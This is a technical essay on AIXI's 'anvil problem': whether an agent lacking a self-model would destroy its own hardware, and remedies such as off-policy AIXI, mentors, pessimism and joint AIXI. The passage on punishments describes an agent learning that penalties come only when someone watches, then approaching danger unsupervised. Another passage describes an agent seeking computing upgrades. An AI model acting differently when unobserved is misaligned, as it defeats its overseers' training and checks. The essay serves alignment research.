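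Wyeth and Hutter suggest treating the shortfall as ignorance instead. On this view, a silent program has merely stopped making predictions, and anything could happen next. The agent values its options by assuming the worst possible continuation. If the lowest reward is 0, the worst continuation is 0 for ever, so the agent makes the same choices as before. In the example with the safe and risky actions, however, the lowest reward is 1, so the worst continuation is 1 for ever. This raises the value of always taking the risk from 2/3 to 4/3, and the agent now prefers the risky action. On a scale from −1 to 0, the worst continuation is −1 for ever, so the agent no longer has a reason to seek an ending. They concede that ignorance alone does not justify this pessimism.

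Another option, which Solomonoff proposed, is to ignore the silent programs and rescale the remaining probabilities. In the three-program example, the chance of a 0 becomes 16/17 and the chance of a 1 becomes 1/17. An agent that uses this method assigns zero probability to its percepts ending. Bensinger's charge of immortalism is therefore true of that agent, although the agent can still consider worlds in which its reward falls to zero and stays there.

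Meulemans and colleagues distinguish two ways in which an interaction can end. The environment may fail to send a percept, or the agent may fail to produce an action. An anvil that crushes the agent's computer causes the second kind. AIXI's hypotheses describe only the environment, so AIXI can represent the event only as the environment sending no more percepts after the anvil lands. That is accurate enough for choosing an action, because no reward follows either kind of ending.

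AIXI still has to give enough weight to the hypothesis that its percepts stop when this particular computer breaks. Bensinger argues in *The Problem with AIXI* that a Cartesian agent could have a detailed and accurate model of its hardware and still not recognise what severe damage to it would mean. Martin and colleagues' definition does not rule this out, because it does not make the shortfall rise as the anvil falls. AIXI has never experienced an end to its percepts, so it would have to infer the danger from milder damage.

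## Learning to avoid damage without a self-model

Engineers could deliberately damage the machine in minor ways that it survives, and a good learner might work out from this what severe damage would do. It could then behave as if it understood its body, although its hypotheses would still leave out the process that chooses its actions.

### Three kinds of training

Bensinger wrote *The Problem with AIXI* as a dialogue between himself and Xia, an invented defender of AIXI. Xia argues that AIXI already has many self-models available, because its environment programs can describe a robot, a camera and a computer. AIXI will adopt such a program if it is the simplest one that predicts the percepts. Xia says AIXI lacks only data, and proposes three ways to provide it.

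- **A sensor on its own memory.** A scanner sweeps over the machine's transistors and adds their states to the agent's observations.
- **Graded punishments.** A person watches the agent and lowers its reward a little when it starts to lift an anvil or wanders towards a volcano.
- **Careful tampering.** Engineers stick a magnet to one fuse, let the agent see that its right arm slows down, and repeat this with many parts before they let the agent loose.

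Xia expects the lessons to carry over to new dangers, because Solomonoff's method is extremely good at finding patterns. An agent that has met eight deadly things, each of which hurt more as it came closer, should recognise a ninth as dangerous.

Bensinger thinks the sensor would achieve little, because no reading from it can change AIXI's built-in assumption that its next action will follow from correct reasoning about its memories. The agent might predict that a certain memory cell will flip without predicting that it will then forget something.

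### What punishments teach

Bensinger's main objections to the punishments are that some dangers give no warning and that keeping the agent away from all of them can defeat its purpose. Engineers can train a robot that does cancer research to avoid every cliff, but a robot that rescues climbers has to work at the edge, where a single wrong movement is fatal.

He then gives three reasons why the training would teach the wrong thing. First, the agent learns what its programmers think is dangerous, which may differ from what is dangerous. If nobody on the team knows that a certain solvent dissolves the insulation on the agent's circuit boards, the agent correctly predicts that nobody will punish it for spilling the solvent, so it has no reason to be careful.

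Small penalties also fail to teach the agent about permanent loss. Suppose an agent earns 1 point per step and has 1,000 steps left. Its trainers have deducted 5 points each time it stood at the edge of a cliff. It assigns a 1 per cent probability to there being 1,000 points at the bottom. It calculates an average gain of 10 points from jumping and a penalty of 5, so it jumps and loses the 1,000 points it would have earned by surviving.

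Xia suggests penalties that grow as the agent nears the edge. The penalty can't be infinite, since the slightest chance of it would outweigh everything else in the agent's calculation. Bensinger accepts that a finite penalty could work if it were about as large as all the reward the agent could still earn. Penalties of 1, 10 and 100 points at three, two and one metres from the edge would make 1,000 a natural guess for the edge itself. He objects that this relies on tricking a superb predictor into expecting a punishment that will never come, and that this expectation might dominate the agent's other decisions. The size of the penalty is reasonable, though, because an agent with an accurate self-model would also count the fall as a loss of 1,000 points.

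Bensinger's remaining reason is that the agent learns it can approach danger without punishment when unsupervised. It notices that a hand moves towards the button before each punishment, and suspects that no punishment will follow when nobody is there to press it. When it gets the chance, it walks to the edge alone and confirms this, still knowing nothing about the fall.

Engineers can weaken this last objection by connecting the reward to sensors in the robot's body, so that heat or strain lowers the reward whether or not anyone is watching. Cole Wyeth recommends such pain signals for an agent's early life, but adds that an agent powerful enough to plan around them would probably destroy itself eventually.

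The three objections are weaker against tampering than against punishment. When a magnet slows the robot's arm, the robot receives less reward because it works more slowly. This requires no supervisor, and no one has to know that magnets are dangerous. Bensinger objects to tampering specifically because the agent may forget the lesson if the engineers tamper with its memory.

### Damage as a change in the world's rules

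Three AIXI specialists commented anonymously on Bensinger's drafts, and one explained how AIXI could represent tampering. For example, the command "left" might extend the robot's left arm before step 718 and its right arm from then on. A world with this change in its rules is still computable, so AIXI has given it some weight from the start. That world gains weight when the camera shows the wrong arm moving.

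The same argument applies to every computable change to the agent's actions or sensors. The specialist says that if no program can compute the change, a computable agent could not understand it either.

Researchers who train agents by trial and error treat faulty actions in the same way. Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, show that random noise in an agent's actions can be "absorbed" into the rules by which the world responds. If a command works 70 per cent of the time, that chance becomes part of how the agent's world works. They trained agents to control three simulated bodies for a million steps each. Noise on the actions noticeably lowered the final scores only when it was large, but even mild noise on the observations did serious harm on the two harder tasks. They warn that the sizes of the two kinds of noise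 are not directly comparable.

The specialist's argument also covers the crushed robot, because AIXI considers worlds in which no command has any effect after step 718 and the reward stays at zero. However, the argument does not show that AIXI would expect the damage before the anvil lands. It also assumes that AIXI's record contains the action AIXI chose. If the wires in the arm are crossed, the record reads "chose left, right arm moved", and AIXI has a mismatch to explain. If a magnet flips the output inside the computer, the record may read "chose right, right arm moved", with no mismatch.

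### Hutter's view

Hutter disagrees with the critics. Wyeth reports that in their conversations Hutter always insisted that AIXI would not drop an anvil on its head, because dualism has not been much of a problem for people, who believed in an immaterial soul for most of history and mostly got along fine.

One reader of *The Problem with AIXI*, who had discussed the matter with Hutter, reported that Hutter expects AIXI to learn about its hardware by watching its own actions through its camera, just as someone writing on paper can see the hand and the pen. AIXI would form a model of its hardware this way, except perhaps the part that produces and stores its actions. But the anvil would destroy that part.

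Human dualists felt pain and feared heights whatever they believed about the soul. People born unable to feel pain often injure themselves badly, even though they know as much about bodies as anyone else. The history of dualism therefore shows that a creature can survive with a false theory of the mind if it has safeguards such as pain and fear. AIXI has no such safeguards unless engineers build them into its rewards.

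Wyeth raised a different objection. When surgeons put electrodes into a brain, the patient's behaviour changes, and people conclude that thinking is physical. Wyeth asked whether AIXI could draw the same conclusion from an experiment on its own hardware. He and Hutter disagreed for some time before they found that they were assuming slightly different rules for what AIXI does after an action it would not have chosen.

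### Two ways to remember a corrupted action

Hutter's definition covers every history that AIXI's own choices could produce. Wyeth and Hutter note in a footnote that in other histories, an optimal policy may technically ignore the rule for choosing actions. Such histories arise when interference makes the executed action differ from the one the agent chose, which Wyeth calls action corruption. The definition needs an addition to deal with action corruption, and there are two candidates.

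Under the natural extension, AIXI updates its hypotheses on the history as it happened, including any actions it would not have chosen, and picks the best action from there. Wyeth compares this to watching a clumsy friend play a video game, then taking over the controller. The viewer learns how the game responds to bad moves, but not that anything is wrong with the controller. If engineers interfere with AIXI's hardware, AIXI treats the resulting actions like the friend's moves and learns nothing about the hardware.

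The alternative ignores the record of actions and recomputes what AIXI would have done. It starts with AIXI's first action, which depends on no earlier events. From this action and the first percept it works out AIXI's second action, and so on up to the present:

$$a^*_t = \pi_{\text{AIXI}}(a^*_1 e_1 \ldots a^*_{t-1} e_{t-1})$$

Here $\pi_{\text{AIXI}}$ is AIXI's policy, with some fixed rule for breaking ties, $e_i$ is the percept at step $i$, and $a^*_t$ is the action AIXI would have chosen at step $t$, which the agent then attempts. Wyeth calls this version off-policy AIXI. In his comparison, the friend now sits in another room and sometimes hacks into the controller. The player knows which button they pressed and sees the character on the screen do something else, so to the player the interference is part of the game.

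### The theorem

Wyeth proves that the off-policy version copes with corruption as well as AIXI would cope with a world that had the corruption built into its rules. Let $\mu$ be the true world and let $f$ describe the corruption, so that $f(a'_i \mid \ldots a_i \ldots)$ is the probability that the machine executes $a'_i$ when the agent attempts $a_i$, given what has happened so far. Let $\mu_f$ be the world with the corruption built in:

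$$\mu_f(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t}) = \sum_{a'_{1:t}} \mu(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a'_{1:t}) \prod_{i=1}^{t} f(a'_i \mid a'_{<i}\, a_i,\, e_{<i})$$

The left-hand side is the probability of the percepts $e_1$ to $e_t$ when the agent attempts the actions $a_1$ to $a_t$. The right-hand side adds up every sequence of actions that the machine might execute instead, and weights each one by how likely the corruption is to produce it. It follows that

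$$V_\mu^{\,f \circ \pi_{\text{off}}} = V_{\mu_f}^{\,\pi_{\text{AIXI}}}$$

where $V$ is expected total reward, the subscript names the world and the superscript names the policy. The symbol $f \circ \pi_{\text{off}}$ stands for the off-policy agent with its actions corrupted.

The proof is short:

1. The off-policy agent's attempted actions depend only on its percepts, because it recomputes them and ignores what the machine executed.
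2. In the true world, the corruption turns each attempt $a^*_i$ into some $a'_i$ with the probability that $f$ gives, and the world responds to $a'_i$.
3. Adding up over all the sequences $a'$ gives the definition of $\mu_f$, with $a^*$ as the attempted actions.
4. Each sequence of percepts is therefore equally likely in both cases, and since the rewards are part of the percepts, the expected rewards are equal too.

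Wyeth interprets this as showing that the off-policy version handles computable corruption optimally. The theorem supports a weaker claim, because AIXI itself may do badly in a particular world. If AIXI would drop the anvil in $\mu_f$, where the anvil permanently disables its commands, then the off-policy version drops it in the true world with the same probability. The theorem therefore reduces a problem about the agent's own hardware to an ordinary learning problem, and the agent's safety depends on what it has learned.

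### A magnet that flips 30 per cent of the outputs

Suppose AIXI controls a robot that earns 1 point whenever its arm pushes a crate to the left, and nothing when the arm pushes it to the right. AIXI has learned this and would choose "left" at every step. A camera shows the arm and everything near the computer. For 100 steps, engineers hold a magnet beside the computer. The magnet flips 30 per cent of the computer's outputs, so 70 crates go left and 30 go right.

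The natural extension remembers choosing "left" 70 times and "right" 30 times. Every crate went where the remembered action should have sent it, so the hypothesis that the magnet does nothing fits the percepts perfectly. AIXI's hypotheses take actions as given, so they don't need to account for why the agent would choose "right" for no reward.

The off-policy version works out that it chose "left" all 100 times, and 30 of the crates went the wrong way. The first wrong crate rules out any world in which the arm always obeys. The observed sequence is about 3,700 times as probable in a world where the magnet flips 30 per cent of the outputs as in one where the crates move at random, which offsets almost 12 extra bits of program length.

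Now suppose the magnet stays where it is, the robot has 1,000 steps left, and carrying the magnet away would take 20 steps without reward.

| | Natural extension | Off-policy version |
|---|---|---|
| Remembered choices during the test | 70 left, 30 right | 100 left |
| Belief about the magnet | It has no effect | It flips about 30% of outputs |
| Expected reward if the magnet stays | 1,000 | 700 |
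| Expected reward if the robot removes it | 980 | 980 |
| Decision | Leaves it | Removes it |
| Average reward in fact | 700 | 980 |

An agent with an accurate self-model would also remove the magnet and earn 980, so the natural extension loses 280 by not modelling itself, while the off-policy version loses nothing. More experience doesn't help the natural extension, because it attributes each new mistake to the clumsy friend.

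The two versions may also treat the anvil differently. In the earlier example, the agent had 1,000 steps left and thought there was a 1 per cent chance that the anvil would double its reward. The natural extension learned nothing about the computer from the magnet, so it may still expect 1,010 from dropping the anvil and 1,000 from leaving it alone, and drop it. The off-policy version has learned that the arm obeys less reliably when something disturbs the computer. If this leads it to assign a probability above 1 per cent to the arm never moving again after the anvil lands, it leaves the anvil alone. At 5 per cent, for example, it expects only 20 + 940 = 960 from dropping it.

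Wyeth expects the off-policy version to learn that its choices control the arm except when something interferes. It could instead conclude that its choices never matter, because the computer's physics determine the arm's movements whether or not there is a magnet. He doubts this because the agent can calculate its own choice with certainty, but would find that choice very hard to predict from the physics of the computer. Suppose there is no magnet, and a physical theory of the computer predicts each movement with a probability of 90 per cent, while the hypothesis that the arm obeys the agent's choice predicts each movement with certainty. After 100 steps, the weight of the physical theory relative to that hypothesis has fallen by a factor of about 38,000.

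### The same difference in ordinary learning algorithms

Simpler agents show a similar pattern. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, tested four learning algorithms on a grid where the agent must reach a goal and can drink a bottle of whisky on the way for a small reward. After the agent drinks it, the environment replaces many of the agent's moves with random ones, which in this test tended to lead away from the goal.

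Two of the algorithms, Q-learning and virtual Sarsa, learned to drink the whisky. They record the move that the environment executed as if it were the agent's own, and they estimate a situation's value from what the agent would choose to do next. They therefore value being drunk as though every later move would go as planned. The other two algorithms learned to avoid the whisky. Empirical Sarsa also records the executed move, but it estimates a situation's value from the moves that actually follow. The evolution strategy compares whole policies by their total reward, so it accounts for the reward lost by drinking the whisky without tracing the cause of the loss.

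Langlois and Everitt add that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa would learn to avoid the whisky if they recorded the attempted move instead of the executed one. They would then treat drunkenness as part of how the world responds to a command. Off-policy AIXI gets the same information by recomputing its choices.

Two of the four algorithms learned to avoid self-damage, although none of the four has a model of its own hardware. They learned by getting drunk many times in a game that always restarted.

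### What the off-policy version needs

The corruption must be computable, and it may depend only on the action the agent attempts and on what has happened so far. A magnet, an overheated chip and a loose connection probably all qualify. An operator who runs a copy of the agent and overrides the original based on what the copy does may not qualify, because the interference then depends on the agent's whole policy. Meulemans and colleagues point out that AIXI assumes its choice of policy is independent of the environment. Langlois and Everitt found the same limit for their algorithms, because interference that depends on the whole policy cannot be treated as part of the world's rules.

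The corruption must also act between the choice and its execution. The off-policy version recomputes its past choices from its memory of its percepts, and the theorem assumes that this memory and the calculation are correct. If a magnet erased part of the memory, the agent would compute what it would have done in a history that never happened. Bensinger's objection about forgetting therefore still applies.

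The theorem holds even if the agent never sees what it did, but the agent then loses information. Suppose the magnet makes a robot unlock a door behind its back. The natural extension remembers unlocking the door, whereas the off-policy version believes it left the door locked. Wyeth proposes that the percepts include an image of the executed action, such as a camera view of the robot's hands, so that the agent can tell exactly what it did. He suggests that human memory may work like this, since people remember seeing their hands move and hearing their own words, and may reconstruct the decisions afterwards.

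Wyeth says his argument about the anvil is well founded only if engineers have built a very good approximation of AIXI. A weaker one makes mistakes. If a chess program looks ten moves ahead and later reviews the game looking 20 moves ahead, it will disagree with some of its earlier moves, although nobody tampered with it. An off-policy agent would count these disagreements as corruption, and might attribute them to a harmless object that happened to be near the computer. Wyeth thinks it might also conclude that more computing power reduces corruption, which would give it a reason to seek upgrades, but he has not been able to prove this. The method also takes much more computation, since at step 1,000 the agent has to work out about 1,000 decisions instead of one.

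Finally, the engineers must tamper safely before they give the agent powerful limbs. Wyeth thinks that off-policy AIXI can learn that it depends on hardware only through interference with its own actions, and perhaps not just by seeing computers. Bensinger emphasises that people have an easier way to learn this, because they can see others die or suffer brain damage and conclude that the same could happen to them. Off-policy AIXI might be able to do this after some tampering. Once it knows that its arm depends on the computer in the corner, it could apply what it has seen falling weights do to other computers.

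A drawback of safe tampering is that its effects always end. The engineers remove the magnet and the arm recovers, so the agent has never seen lasting corruption. Bensinger makes a similar point about punishments, which have always ended in the agent's experience. He adds that an agent could learn to fear partial damage and still hope that total damage would free it, like people who think that brain injury clouds the mind but brain death releases it.

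One reader of *The Problem with AIXI* proposed an experiment that would include permanent losses. The agent runs on several machines that are in different places and share their data, and it learns that whenever one is destroyed, it can no longer see or act there. Another reader asked why the agent should mind losing its ability to see or act in a building in New York. The first replied that it should mind only if it achieves less afterwards, and that an agent with a self-model would have no other reason to care either. The rule that a destroyed machine never works again also applies to the last machine, and a program that made an exception for it would be longer.

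## Fatal exploration that a self-model does not prevent

An agent can learn from tampering and punishment only if it survives them. A commenter on Bensinger's posts saw this as the real source of the anvil problem. The commenter argued that anyone who learns by trial and error can die from their first mistake, and that this has "nothing to do with whether the agent can represent itself in its own model".

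Suppose a robot knows its own hardware perfectly, including that 400 volts would destroy it. It needs to charge and finds two unmarked sockets. Its self-model covers what each voltage would do to it, but not which socket carries 400 volts.

### Worlds where every loss can be won back

An environment is ergodic if the agent can get from any situation to any other by taking suitable actions, so no mistake is final. A program that plays one chess game after another is in an ergodic environment, because a new game follows each defeat.

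A self-driving car cannot make up for a crash by driving superbly afterwards. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, reduce the problem to a choice they call "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high reward forever, the other to low reward forever, and the agent has no way to know beforehand which is which. Researchers can assume that all errors are recoverable, give the agent knowledge in advance, or let it ask for help. Most make the first assumption, even though some real errors are irreversible.

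### Why a guarantee of success is fatal

An agent in a world with traps cannot promise to do as well as if it had known everything from the start. Theorists therefore use a more lenient standard called asymptotic optimality. Let $V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t})$ be the future reward that an agent with policy $\pi$ can expect in environment $\nu$ after the history $h_{<t}$, with later rewards discounted and the total scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Let $V^*_\nu(h_{<t})$ be the most that any policy could expect from the same point. The agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment and with probability 1,

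$$V^*_\nu(h_{<t}) - V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t}) \to 0$$

It is weakly asymptotically optimal if only the average gap over time has to shrink to zero:

$$\frac{1}{t}\sum_{k=1}^{t}\left[V^*_\nu(h_{<k}) - V^\pi_\nu(h_{<k})\right] \to 0$$

Suppose one slot machine pays out two times in three and another one time in three. An agent that plays the worse machine at steps 10, 100, 1,000 and so on forever is weakly optimal because these plays become rare, but it is not strongly optimal because each one again lowers its expected reward below that of the best policy.

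Both definitions compare the agent with the best policy available from its current position. An agent stuck in a trap counts as optimal because no policy could do better there.

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves that even this lenient standard is dangerous. The proof relies on the "No Heaven Assumption", that no course of action in the true world brings close to the maximum reward for ever. Under this assumption, any given event will, with probability 1, either happen to a strongly optimal agent or become inaccessible to it. An event is inaccessible once the agent no longer keeps meeting recognisable situations in which some fixed plan would have a fair chance of causing it.

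If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its power before none of its actions could harm it. Nearly the same result holds for weakly optimal agents.

The proof shows that such an agent must try everything:

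1. Take any plan, such as releasing the anvil over the computer. Suppose the agent carries it out only $n$ times, although the opportunity keeps coming back.
2. Imagine another world that behaves exactly like the true one until the agent has carried out the plan $n+1$ times, and then gives the maximum reward for ever. This world is computable, so the agent's guarantee covers it.
3. The agent never makes attempt $n+1$, so it has the same experiences in both worlds and behaves the same way in both.
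4. In the imagined world, the best policy has a value of 1 at every opportunity. The agent's own value stays below 1 by some margin, because of the No Heaven Assumption. The gap never closes, which contradicts the guarantee.
5. The agent must therefore carry out the plan infinitely often. If each attempt has at least a 1 per cent chance of destroying it, its chance of surviving 500 attempts is below 1 per cent, and this chance goes on falling towards zero.

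The argument doesn't depend on what the agent knows about itself. An agent that has the guarantee will eventually drop the anvil, even if its self-model is perfect. The theorem doesn't establish when this will happen, and it applies only to agents that have the guarantee.

One of the three recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing something wonderful. Every agent that always avoids cliffs has to accept that it might be missing something too.

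### AIXI stops exploring

Laurent Orseau showed in 2010 that AIXI is not asymptotically optimal, so the theorem does not apply to it. AIXI explores only while it expects to benefit, and it can stop exploring permanently.

Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified agent that has two buttons. Button 0 always gives a reward of 1/2. Button 1 has an even chance of never giving a reward. Otherwise, it starts giving a reward of 1 at some unknown step, most likely an early one, and continues from then on. The agent discounts future rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step. At the first step, trying button 1 once is worth 0.5875 and never trying it is worth 0.5, so the agent has reason to explore. Suppose it tries button 1 at step 100 and gets nothing. It is now 99 per cent sure that the button will never give a reward, and another try is worth at most about 0.46, less than the 0.5 from button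 0. It therefore never presses button 1 again, even if the rewards start at step 150.

Simulations show the same behaviour. In *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Aslanides, Leike and Hutter ran a computable approximation of AIXI in a small maze where one tile gave a reward three times out of four. The agent had effectively stopped exploring by about step 150. In a larger maze, it found a poor source of reward and stayed there, never discovering the better one.

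These agents lost some reward by stopping exploration early, but in a world with traps, stopping early could save them. It might not, because AIXI may reach a trap while it still estimates that exploring is worthwhile. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, note that whether AIXI avoids traps or heads into them depends on its prior.

### Bad priors

Solomonoff's prior depends on the choice of universal machine, which decides which programs are short. For prediction the choice matters little, since changing the machine adds at most a constant to the number of errors. For an agent that acts, it can matter enormously. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, build what they call a dogmatic prior in three steps:

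1. They pick any computable policy $\pi$ and any small number $\varepsilon$.
2. They define a world that behaves just as an ordinary universal prior predicts while the agent follows $\pi$, and gives zero reward for ever after the agent first departs from it.
3. They give this world a weight of $1/2$ and the ordinary prior a weight of $\varepsilon/2$.

The result is still a universal prior, because every computable world keeps some weight. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, AIXI is 99 per cent sure that disobedience leads to zero reward for ever, so it values disobeying at less than 0.01. It follows $\pi$ as long as it expects more than 0.01 from obeying. Experience cannot correct the belief, because the world that punishes disobedience and the ordinary prior make the same predictions for an agent that obeys. If $\pi$ predicts only every third bit of a sequence correctly, AIXI does too, and scores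 worse than random guessing.

This bears on Yudkowsky's prediction that AIXI will drop the anvil. If $\pi$ is the rule "release the anvil over the computer at the first opportunity" and $\varepsilon$ is small enough, there is a universal prior under which AIXI follows this rule. If $\pi$ is "never touch the anvil", there is another under which AIXI leaves it alone as long as its expected reward stays high enough. So neither Yudkowsky's prediction nor Hutter's prediction that AIXI will not drop the anvil can be true for every choice of universal machine.

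Leike and Hutter also describe an "indifference prior" that makes all actions look equally good to an agent with a fixed lifespan. Whether that agent drops an anvil on itself depends on how its designers break ties.

They regard the machines behind these priors as unnatural. But nobody has found a definition that settles which machines are natural, and the unnatural ones can be close to ordinary ones. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, any program for the ordinary machine needs at most seven extra bits to run on the dogmatic one.

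More exploration would let AIXI overcome a bad prior. Meulemans and colleagues mention Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws one hypothesis at random according to its probability, acts for a while as if it were true, and then draws again. This makes the agent weakly asymptotically optimal, but it also brings back the danger of fatal exploration. If the agent gives a 1 per cent probability to a world in which the anvil brings riches, it will pick that world in about one of every 100 draws and act on it.

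### Learning from a mentor

Parents deal with this problem by keeping a child's surroundings close to ergodic. Cohen and colleagues write that "Breaking an arm is fine; breaking a neck is not." Their agent, Mentee, leaves exploration to a mentor, who may be a person or a program that its designers trust. The more Mentee expects to learn from watching the mentor act, the more likely it is to hand over control. When it keeps control, it maximises expected reward as AIXI does. Cohen and colleagues prove that Mentee eventually does at least as well as its mentor, while the chance that it hands over control approaches zero.

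In a test, Mentee moved through a grid of 100 cells, each with a one-in-five chance of containing a trap that gave a reward of −30 at every step for ever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Mentee handed control to the mentor on about 7 per cent of steps. It earned more reward than the mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee has no model of its own hardware. Only its exploration is safe, so it can still walk into a trap while following a plan it wrongly rates as good.

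*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) shows that, in general, an algorithm that can ask a mentor for help must either keep asking forever or almost certainly cause a catastrophe, unless the mentor's way of acting is simple enough to learn. That result covers only avoiding catastrophe, and the later work by Plaut and colleagues adds a guarantee of high reward. The guarantee depends on what is right in one situation usually being right in similar ones, so their agent asks for help when a situation is unlike any it has met. In the long run, its average reward per step catches up with the mentor's, and its requests become rare.

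### Assuming the worst

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, make the agent cautious about its own plans as well. Their agent ranks the worlds it considers by probability and keeps the most probable ones until together they exceed a share $\beta$ of its belief. It then picks the policy whose worst result in any of these worlds is best:

$$\pi^\beta = \arg\max_{\pi} \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}^\beta} V^\pi_\nu$$

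Here $\mathcal{M}^\beta$ is the set of worlds the agent has kept. The agent tends to defer to a mentor when the mentor seems likely to do much better, and always defers when every option has a worst case of zero.

An agent might assign a 97 per cent probability to the anvil changing nothing, 2 per cent to its reward stopping and 1 per cent to its reward doubling. With $\beta$ at 95 per cent, it considers only the world where nothing changes, so it ignores the danger. With $\beta$ at 98 per cent, it also considers the world where the reward stops. The worst case for dropping the anvil is then zero, so the agent leaves it alone.

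Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably never causes an event that has not happened before, unless the mentor causes it first. For any such event, they consider a world that matches the true one until the event occurs and then gives no reward. Until then, this world's predictions are as good as the true world's, so no evidence counts against it. This was a problem for AIXI earlier, because experience could not raise the weight of programs that halt after the anvil lands. A pessimistic agent only needs their weight to stay large enough for it to keep considering them.

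That can require extreme caution. The chance of failure is at most $(1-\beta)/(c\,w)$, where $w$ is the initial weight of the true world and $c$ is the weight of the threatening world relative to it. Suppose $w$ is one half and describing the event takes 20 extra bits, so $c$ is about a millionth. To keep the chance of failure below 1 per cent, the agent may ignore only about five billionths of its belief. Cohen and Hutter concede that the agent is intractable except with very simple sets of worlds.

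Ebtekar and Cohen get a similar effect by making the agent believe that rewards can be as low as $-L$, although the true rewards lie between 0 and 1. Suppose the agent earns 0.9 per step and considers an untried action that might raise this to 1. If it believed the worst possible reward was 0 per step, it would accept a risk of up to 10 per cent. With $L = 100$, it refuses any risk above about 0.1 per cent.

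When its prospects look bad, the agent yields to a mentor. It also yields at random, with a probability that falls from 10 per cent at step 1,000 to 1 per cent at step 1,000,000. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent becomes competitive with its best mentor, and that it never triggers a simple kind of unprecedented event before a mentor has.

Caution also works for agents that imitate. The learner in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) deliberately underestimates how likely the demonstrator is to take each action, and the remaining probability is its chance of asking for help. If it gives 60 per cent to "left" and 10 per cent to "right", it asks 30 per cent of the time. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) recommends using such a learner to constrain a reward-seeking agent, and sums up the resulting rule as "Don't do anything I might never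 do".

This caution reduces reward when the world is safe. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) compares ordinary agents with one that plans for the worst case because it does not assign a probability to whether its world contains a trap. When the world was fairly safe, the cautious agent lost substantially more reward than the ordinary ones.

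### Two causes of the same accident

An agent may drop the anvil because it does not know that falling anvils crush computers, or because it does not know that its choices come from the computer under the anvil. The earlier example distinguishes these two causes. It has a reward of 1 per step, 1,000 steps left and a 1 per cent chance that dropping the anvil doubles the reward.

| | Knows the anvil would probably crush the computer | Does not know it |
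|---|---|---|
| Accurate self-model | Leaves the anvil alone and earns 1,000 | Drops it and earns 20 on average |
| No self-model | Drops it and earns 20 on average | Drops it and earns 20 on average |

The agent in the bottom left cell has the actual anvil problem. It can predict the wreckage in detail, but it drops the anvil because it expects to go on choosing and earning afterwards. An otherwise identical agent with a self-model earns 980 more. In the right-hand column the difference is zero, because both agents die from not knowing what anvils do. The commenter's claim therefore holds only for the right-hand column.

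The columns are not wholly independent, because an agent with a self-model can treat a crushed computer across the room as evidence about what could happen to its own. Bensinger pointed out that people learn from the deaths of others. The commenter answered that people are also born with the idea that death is bad, which designers would have to give a machine.

A mentor who never touches anvils can protect the agent in all four cells, with or without a self-model. But the agent then avoids the anvil only because no mentor has touched one. If no mentor has ever installed a faster processor, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably refuse that upgrade too, whereas an agent that knows what its processor does for it can tell the upgrade from the anvil.

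## Including the agent in its own model

Without a mentor, an agent needs a world model that includes its own decision-making process to tell whether a change to itself would improve or destroy it. AIXI's hypotheses leave out this process, and its planning rule assumes that it will make its later choices as planned. Since 2012, theorists have defined several agents that differ from AIXI in their hypotheses, their planning rule or both.

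### Predicting actions along with percepts

The most direct repair is to apply Solomonoff's method to the whole history, actions included, as Wyeth and Hutter do with an agent they call joint AIXI. Its hypotheses are programs that print alternating actions and percepts, so they must account for what the agent does as well as what it sees. To judge an action, joint AIXI uses the probability of each next percept given the history and that action, then plans ahead as AIXI does.

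AIXI changes the weight of a hypothesis only when a percept arrives. Joint AIXI also changes it after each action, because some programs predicted that action better than others:

$$w_i(ha) = \frac{w_i\,\nu_i(ha)}{\sum_j w_j\,\nu_j(ha)}$$

Here $w_i$ is the starting weight of program $i$, and $\nu_i(ha)$ is the probability it gives to the history $h$ followed by the action $a$. Suppose a robot considers two programs equally probable. In one, its makers built a cautious model, which takes the stairs 90 per cent of the time, and sent it to a building with a faulty lift. In the other, they built a bold model, which takes the stairs 10 per cent of the time, and sent it to a building with a sound lift. If the robot takes the stairs, it becomes 90 per cent sure that the lift is faulty, although it has not seen the lift.

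Joint AIXI can fail to learn something that looks trivial. Suppose the agent sends a 0 or a 1, and the world returns the same digit as the reward. AIXI learns this quickly, because the program for this world predicts every percept with certainty whatever the actions are. Joint AIXI's programs have to predict the actions too, and a program that treats them as coin flips loses weight to any program that predicts them better. Wyeth and Hutter show that for some infinite sequences of actions, joint AIXI never becomes reliably certain that the next percept will copy the last action.

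Wyeth and Hutter also study a rescaled version of the predictor, which ignores programs that have stopped printing, and this version does learn to expect the right digit on the same sequences. So the original must also stop expecting the wrong digit, and the probability missing from the right one goes to programs that print nothing more. For example, the original might give 0.70 to the right digit, 0.01 to the wrong one and 0.29 to no digit at all. Rescaling would then give the right digit 0.70/0.71, or about 99 per cent. If the missing probability is a chance of death, as Martin and colleagues propose, joint AIXI keeps giving some probability to its own death in a world that does nothing except echo it.

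Rescaling works in every world that has no randomness and never stops sending percepts, whatever the agent does. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the result extends to worlds with randomness, but nobody has settled the question. Rescaling also brings back the immortalism that Bensinger criticized.

The proof lets an opponent pick the actions, and joint AIXI might never pick the sequences that cause the failure. No program can compute those sequences. But joint AIXI, like AIXI, is harder to compute than any of its hypotheses, so Wyeth and Hutter have no useful guarantee about what it will do.

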